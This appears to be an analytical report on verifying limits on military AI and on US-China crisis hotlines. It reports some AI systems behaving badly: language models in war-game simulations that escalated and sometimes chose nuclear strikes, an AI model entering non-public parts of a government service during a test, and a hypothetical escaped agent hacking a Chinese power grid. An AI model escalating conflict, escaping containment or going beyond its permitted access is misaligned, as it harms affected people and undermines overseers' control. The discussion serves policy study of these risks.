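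The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that attack satellites, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American satellites. Drones pose the same problem, because an army can use the same machine in both permitted and forbidden ways.

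Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 military technologies, and the results fit it well. But the 24 do not include AI, and they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI often does. They discuss AI in their conclusion, where they predict "insurmountable challenges". That prediction is plausible for drones, which are in the data, but less certain for AI as a whole, which includes both software small enough to fit on a drone and training sites the size of a factory.

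### Watching what armies do

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states can't verify limits on a technology, they should limit behaviour instead. A rival can see the effects of an attack without entering a base or reading code, but it can respond only after the damage is done.

Countries could check compliance with rules whose violation is visible. If two countries agreed to keep armed drones out of a strait, or away from each other's missile submarines, radar operators could see a drone cross the line without knowing whether a person or a program was flying it. Such a rule would prevent some of the accidents people fear from autonomous weapons, even if it didn't mention autonomy.

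If a treaty required human approval for attacks, the proof of compliance would have to come from the attacker. An army could record each approval in a sealed log and show it to a neutral investigator later. Baker and colleagues describe something similar for AI chips, which would sign certificates stating what programs they had run. A log might prove that somebody pressed a button, but not that the person had looked at the image of the target or had time to think. A government with something to hide could also claim that the enemy had destroyed the log along with the control station.

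### Checking nuclear command and control

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons concerns far fewer people and buildings than a rule on drones, but governments guard these most closely, and the software is spreading beyond them. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command and control to a wider network in which AI sorts and analyses information for commanders. To find out how much the software influenced a launch decision, an inspector would have to follow the data through that network. The inspector would then learn how the United States detects an attack, and perhaps how to prevent that detection.

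Even inspectors with complete access might miss dangerous behaviour that is rare. The same paper describes simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All of them escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. If a model that advises a president would wrongly recommend a launch in one crisis out of 1,000, an inspector who ran 500 simulated crises would have a 61% chance of never seeing it happen.

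### Checking the computing sites that train models

Data centres are the most promising target for inspectors. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months, so the sites are large and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors who found a site would still have to establish how its chips had been used. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts data centres with nuclear plants, where inspectors can measure whether uranium is suitable for power stations or for bombs. In a data centre, they would find no physical trace showing whether the chips had been used for a permitted or forbidden purpose.

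Baker and colleagues propose that companies and governments declare their large computing sites and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- the declared work really took place as described
- that work complied with the rules
- the known sites did no other large-scale work
- there are no hidden sites

A state that cheats will choose the method least likely to be discovered. If inspectors can account for every chip at known sites but have only a 10% chance of finding a hidden site, a state that builds one has a 90% chance of escaping detection.

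Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points by itself.

| Layer | What it would detect | What is ready | What still has to be built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Programs, models or data that differ from the declaration | Basic versions in some chips, which experts could probably hack | Much more secure designs, and possibly replacements for existing chips |
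| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Designs on paper | The taps, software to analyse the traffic, and small computing centres that both sides trust |
| Sensors for power use, heat and so on | Chips doing more work than their owner declared | Power meters | Reliable ways to turn readings into amounts of computing, and tests for faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about and reports | Nearly everything | Protection for staff, and regular contact with inspectors |
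| Interviews with staff | Stories that don't match | Nearly everything | Agreed limits on the questions |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Spy agencies already do this | No new public technology |

Inspectors might combine several simple checks, including power measurements. Suppose a company declares that a site spent three months training a certain model. Inspectors could rerun random stretches of the training on a computer they trust, to see whether they get roughly the same results. They could then compare the site's power use with what the declared work should have needed. If the declared training explains only 70% of the electricity, the company would have to account for the rest. Power readings are imprecise, however, so a small forbidden project could go undetected if its power use fell within the margin of error.

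The chips themselves could give a much more exact record, but their security is poor. Companies often put speed before security, and a rival government may not trust the factory that made the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million leading chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cable taps avoid some of these problems because engineers could add them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for such a device but does not address hidden sites.

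Human sources need less preparation than other ways of checking compliance. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, so many people could reveal a secret project of that size. But a government could restrict a forbidden project to a small group of loyal employees, and it would need fewer of them as AI does more of the research.

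Hidden sites are probably the hardest part of checking limits on military AI. Satellites can find most large data centres, but not necessarily one underground or inside what looks like an ordinary factory. A state could also spread its computing over many small sites. Inspectors could instead track chips from manufacture to destruction, although millions are already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines whether such tracking is technically feasible, but not whether governments would allow it.

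Progress since the 2025 proposal has been limited. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists power monitoring and physical inspection among the methods that governments could use now, but finds that the methods a treaty would need most are still in development. A chip that stops working unless it receives a licence would be very good at preventing violations, but whoever controlled the licences could also shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore want any such action to require approval from several parties.

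The proposal would do little about the drone, because it covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. Better methods also let developers do more with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power would gradually become less effective. Governments could try to restrict the research that produces those methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

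### How long could a pause last?

An agreement also has to be worth the cost of checking it. Gan's model from November 2026 shows how that cost might determine how long two countries could keep to a pause in developing the most advanced AI. The model covers AI development, not weapons, and Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the argument.

Suppose two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop improving their AI models for 36 months. The pause is worth 2.5 to each country if both comply, while a race is worth 1. A country that secretly resumes work gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if the other finds out in time and restarts too. Cheating is therefore worth less than complying once the chance of timely discovery exceeds about 32%.

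The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a violation. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheated on the first day would need a year to catch up with the leader, but one that waited two years would need less than six months. Finding violations faster costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing.

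| Months into the pause | Time the follower would need to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Less than the 1.5 gained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

In the model, cooperation holds until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8. After that, a country that cheated could not catch up before the pause ended, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation would never start, because the countries would have to pay 1.72 from the first day.

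Cooperation also depends on how quickly the leader could restart after discovering a violation. If that took two months, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. A follower that was only six months behind and had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not agree to pause at all at the original cost of monitoring. The prospects for a pause between Washington and Beijing would therefore get worse as China caught up, unless monitoring became cheaper.

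The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan took some inputs from a scenario in which racing to build advanced AI is extremely dangerous, but gave the governments in the main example a milder view of the risk. With the scenario's risks, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, the leader would rather wait than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not believable. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out any damage from exposing secrets, the harm that matters most in Coe and Vaynman's theory. For two armed rivals, the true burden of monitoring could easily be more than double what Gan counts.

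### Is the sceptics' case convincing?

The sceptics' best argument is that inspectors of AI systems would learn either too little or too much. Vaynman and Volpe expect any signs of military use to lie deep in the source code. An inspector who could read enough of it to judge whether a system had a military use would also learn about other weapons and commercial products that the agreement doesn't cover.

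Baker and colleagues propose testing models inside a sealed computer. A model's owner would load the model, inspectors would load their test, and the computer would output only a pass or a fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential tests of this general kind with Anthropic. The INF Treaty's factory-gate scanner, which checked containers for banned missiles without opening them, relied on the same principle. If this approach worked for AI, high integration would matter much less, because inspectors would not see whatever else the model could reveal.

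This is a good answer in principle, but both sides would have to trust the sealed computer. Each would suspect the other of hiding a spying device in it or rigging it to give false results, and both have intelligence agencies that could do so. New monitoring technology can also expose more than intended, a risk that the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* raises about AI itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI programs might one day act as inspectors and have their memories wiped afterwards, but don't yet know when such programs would be reliable enough.

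Another reply is that verification doesn't have to be perfect. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of not being caught. A government that expected its rival to weigh the odds calmly might accept that risk, while one that feared losing a war would want a much better chance of discovery.

Supporters of verification can also point to nuclear inspections, which governments have accepted on a very large scale. International inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use such inspections to steal industrial secrets. But according to Vaynman and Volpe, they also saw that inspections could give Moscow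 less reason to attack by convincing it that West Germany was not building a bomb. The precedent is weaker for AI because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of an army and an economy, while a leading AI company's data centre may serve hospitals, banks and the air force on the same day.

Inspectors would also need a rule for what to conclude when a state refuses them access. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. That would discourage stalling, but the same presumption led the US government to misread Iraq in 2002.

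Sceptics are right to doubt that limits on most AI weapons could be checked, because the forbidden feature can be a few lines of code and even an army that complies has good reasons to keep the rest secret. They are too pessimistic about large computing sites, where inspectors can start with something physical and the remaining problems are partly engineering ones. Some experts in the United States and China seem to agree that verification is worth pursuing. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that it could widen the range of AI risks on which the two governments can cooperate.

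Little money has gone into the engineering so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and expected another $2–10 million for similar work in 2025. They recommend building prototypes and inviting the best hackers, including intelligence agencies, to try to break them before mass production begins. If governments wait for a treaty before starting this work, their negotiators will have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and satellite photographs.

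## Do hotlines and warnings between rivals work?

Hotlines and similar measures can stop an accident from turning into a war, but only if both sides want to use them. The United States and the Soviet Union often did. China has repeatedly left American calls unanswered during crises, so the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September may fail when it is needed.

These steps limit no weapons, so they avoid most of the problems of inspecting drones or data centres.

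### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link. The link used teleprinters rather than telephones so that leaders could read each message carefully before answering. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour.

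The United States and the Soviet Union first made serious use of the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel later called a mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet commanders could have taken this for an American intervention against Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to explain where the aircraft were going and why, and the Soviet premier replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

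*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) says that Washington and Moscow used the hotline dozens of times. It quotes Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who in 1983 called the hotline "invaluable in major crises". He was proposing improvements to it that year, so he had a reason to praise it. Nobody can prove that the hotline prevented a war, but the message about the *Liberty* shows how it might have.

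Leaders can also lie over a hotline. When President Carter used the US-Soviet hotline in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed that government's leader.

### Rules for ships at sea

In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. Ships on both sides often cut across each other's paths and aimed guns at each other. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships watching a foreign vessel to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. It also banned mock attacks and required several days' notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

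By American estimates, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by 1983. Better relations may explain the early part of this decline. But incidents did not return to their old level even though relations were bad again by 1980, so the agreement probably had an effect of its own.

The American and Soviet navies met all over the world, so each had something to gain from the other's good behaviour. Their agreement helped much less when one side objected to the other's presence in an area. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet coastal waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. China similarly objects to American patrols near its coast.

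### What happened when Washington called Beijing

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their armed forces meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement set no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. The two governments announced a telephone link between their presidents that April and agreed on one between their defence ministries in 2008. A memorandum in 2014 added rules for encounters.

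The South China Morning Post notes that the limits of the 1998 agreement became clear within three years. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days.

The table draws mainly on Freeman and McFarland's account.

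| Year | Event | What happened to the American message |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | NATO bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | EP-3 collision | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges radio messages, then ignores them |
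| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | The top American general gets through and reassures his counterpart |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and the top general can't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China refuses the defence secretary's call |

After the balloon incident, China's defence ministry said it had refused to talk because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". American officials had thought the hotline was meant for such incidents.

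Part of the problem is bureaucratic. An Asia Society expert told Semafor that officials in Beijing must approve everything the Chinese military says, at any level. Freeman and McFarland add that junior officers who spoke directly to a foreign government could face accusations of foreign influence. But the 2020 call suggests China can answer when it wants to. It feared an attack then and welcomed the reassurance. In 2023 it had little to learn from a call and could show its anger by refusing one.

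Contacts have improved since then. In July 2026 a Pentagon official called military communication "stronger than it has been in years", according to Stars and Stripes (2026), though he said this at a Chinese embassy party for the army's anniversary. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries would sign September's planned memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

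The old maritime agreement is also still in use. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) describes a meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November where officers reviewed how the two sides had followed the 2014 rules.

The memorandum has moved slowly. Tserkovny (2026), in the Russian magazine *Profil*, cites a South China Morning Post report attributing the delay to disagreements inside the American administration. Neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December. The Chinese and American summaries of the November meetings don't mention AI, which fits the Chinese military's earlier reluctance to discuss it.

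### Seatbelts for speeders

Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis channels mainly help the United States, a complaint Freeman and McFarland summarise as "seatbelts for speeders". American ships and aircraft operate close to China, while Chinese forces rarely do the same near the American mainland. If both sides know they can contain an accident, American commanders may feel safer continuing these patrols or making them bolder.

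Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat, wrote for the Stimson Center that Beijing believes uncertainty about how it would respond makes Washington more careful, especially over Taiwan. A channel that removed this uncertainty would make Washington less careful. Thornton also thought the US–Soviet agreements were a poor model because the superpowers reached them while relations were improving and their forces were roughly equal.

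Suppose American aircraft fly 1,000 missions a year near China, one mission in 1,000 ends in an accident, and one accident in 20 leads to a serious crisis. The yearly chance of a crisis is about 5%. Now suppose a reliable hotline halves the danger from each accident, and the United States feels safe enough to fly 1,500 missions. The chance of a crisis falls to about 3.8%, but China has to put up with 500 more flights. China could therefore dislike the hotline even if it made war less likely. The United States would have to more than double its flights before a crisis became more likely than it was without the hotline.

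The United States replies that accidents will happen anyway and that open lines of communication keep them small. The Express Tribune reports that the US military has pushed for contact with Chinese officers at senior and working levels for this reason. The US government also considers its patrols lawful and does not intend to stop them.

China cut several military channels in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Two American cruisers still sailed through the Taiwan Strait before the end of the month, so cutting contact did not restrain the United States much. It's harder to show that talking restrains China. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, and reported fewer after Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts that November. But relations improved generally at that time, and Xi could have ordered his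 pilots to behave better without any hotline.

China accepts some hotlines. In 2023 it agreed to set up a secure defence telephone link with Singapore, according to USIP (2023). Singapore does not send spy planes along the Chinese coast, and a line to its defence ministry would not make American patrols safer.

The objection applies less directly to AI incidents. An AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) can escape from either a Chinese or an American laboratory. So each country would sometimes send warnings and sometimes receive them, as the two navies did in 1972.

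### What would the AI channel carry?

*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and his Chinese counterpart discussed uncontrolled AI agents, and terrorists or criminals using AI for cyber or biological attacks. EconoTimes reports that in November Bessent spoke of each country notifying the other about a serious incident involving its own models. That would cover fewer dangers than the two men had discussed. Neither government has yet published a threshold for sending a notification.

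A recent case shows how hard the threshold would be to set. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a test in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have called this a minor error, while Beijing might have called it an intrusion into a government network.

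Bessent told Axios about a different case, in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. A rule that each country must report on its own models would have made China responsible for the warning, although the Americans may have known first. If the Americans had sent the warning, China would have asked what else Anthropic had seen.

During the Cold War, it was clearer when rivals should warn each other than it is with AI. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and risk starting a war. An explosion is hard to miss or to classify as something else. AI incidents range from a chatbot's mistake to an attack on an air-defence network, and a company may need days to find out which kind it is dealing with.

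It isn't clear who would answer a message either, since Bessent's Treasury doesn't monitor AI models or command forces. Asia Society warns that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they learn, leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that both delegations pair senior officials with technical experts. This pairing would also help during an incident, because a diplomat can't tell an escaped AI agent from a state attack.

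Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a separate military hotline. One government could use it to tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report. The main danger is that one country's defensive AI automatically reacts to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack.

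### An escaped agent, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in computer networks, under a contract with the Pentagon. The agent escapes from the test and, without orders from anyone in Washington, breaks into a power company in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan. The power company also supplies a naval base.

| Hour | What happens | What could go wrong |
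|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the power company's network | Neither government knows |
| 2 | Chinese software finds the intruder, traces it to American servers and starts probing them | American defenders may think China has attacked first |
| 4 | The company realises what has happened | It may call its lawyers before it calls the government |
| 6 | American officials discuss whether to warn Beijing | They have no agreed threshold, and may argue over which channel to use |
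| 8 | Washington sends a message calling the break-in unauthorised | An attacker could send the same message |
| 9 | The duty officer in Beijing asks for permission to reply | Washington hears nothing and may assume the worst |
| 12 | Beijing asks how to remove the agent | The answer may expose a weakness that American spies also use |

Chinese engineers might cut the network off without help, so the message would matter mainly for whether China retaliated. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the break-in was deliberate, and they expect an innocent American government to send the message every time and a guilty one to send it 80% of the time. After reading it, they should still put the chance of a deliberate attack at about 26%, so the message would barely help.

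Suppose that Washington also tells Beijing how the agent got in and how to remove it. An attacker would share this perhaps only 10% of the time, so Chinese suspicion should fall to about 4%. Warnings are therefore most believable when they reveal something the sender would rather keep secret. The transparency–security trade-off applies here too, but the sender can choose what to reveal and doesn't have to admit inspectors. A government that wanted its warnings believed could decide in advance which details it was willing to give up.

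Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-based hotline that lets an officer acknowledge a message without formally replying. This could solve the problem at hour nine if the Chinese officer wasn't allowed to answer, but not if Beijing was silent on purpose.

Even a good channel may be too slow. The experts in the Reuters report warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Melanie Sisson of Brookings therefore proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems, a limit on behaviour that would work before anyone had to send a message.

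### Talk, but don't sign?

Lonergan argues that the September agreement should be judged as a set of confidence-building measures, not as arms control. The dialogue and incident channel have no enforcement or verification, and they won't slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. By the standard of confidence-building, the channel would succeed if it prevented one misunderstanding, even if neither army gave up any drones.

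It is right not to expect confidence-building measures to limit weapons, but this standard is easy to abuse because officials can then count each meeting as progress. A measure should at least give one side better information than it had before, which a hotline doesn't do if nobody answers it.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit in May, supports talks and crisis channels but opposes binding limits. It cites Japan's exit from the naval limits, which other navies had planned around, and the secret Soviet germ weapons programme as cautionary examples. R Street thinks AI offers even more room for such behaviour, because a model's abilities are harder to measure than a ship's tonnage. It also worries that finance officials will want something impressive to announce and drift into commitments that only the United States would keep.

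R Street is right that a promise nobody can check may restrain only the honest side, but its full title goes too far in telling Americans not to "sign anything". The Moscow hotline, which R Street praises, began with a signed memorandum. The naval agreement of 1972 was also signed, and its annual meetings continued through several changes of president. The unsigned AI talks that Biden started did not continue under his successor. Signing a procedure for reporting incidents would also do the United States little harm if China ignored it.

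Supporters of binding limits have the opposite worry, that talking will replace restraint. A president who can announce a hotline may feel less pressure to negotiate about the weapons themselves. Bessent gave them some reason for concern on CNBC when he said, according to AsiaOne, that competition over AI would not affect the Shenzhen understanding and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. An army might also take more risks with poorly tested systems if its commanders thought a telephone call could repair the damage.

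The Cold War record doesn't give much support to the objection that talking about accidents uses up rivals' willingness to limit weapons. The superpowers agreed on the hotline about six weeks before they agreed on the test ban, and signed the naval agreement in the same week as SALT I. China and the United States have had crisis channels since 1998 without agreeing to any limits, but they had so many other reasons to refuse limits that the channels probably made little difference. The objection would become much stronger if either government cited the AI channel as a reason not to discuss autonomous weapons.

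### How to tell whether a channel works

The number of meetings is poor evidence that a hotline works, because China has often negotiated new channels after a crisis and then ignored them in the next one. Regular tests would provide better evidence. Each government could send the other a short message at an unannounced hour every week and record how long it took to be acknowledged. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for building a habit of talking early, and routine tests would be an easy way to start one.

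Harder tests could use invented incidents like the one in Fujian. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* draws on more than 15 years of crisis simulations with Chinese scholars and retired officers, so both countries already have people who know how to run them. An exercise would test whether the staff could agree on what counted as an incident and find someone with the authority to reply, though not what Xi or Trump would do when angry.

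The most convincing evidence that hotlines and warnings work would be a real warning that revealed something embarrassing and led the other side to hold back. A channel that stayed open through a dispute over Taiwan would also be a good sign, because earlier channels did not. For encounters between ships and aircraft, the governments should measure accidents relative to the number of patrols, since fewer accidents might only mean fewer patrols. Both sides may keep successful warnings secret for years, but they could publish response times from the tests without revealing the messages' contents.
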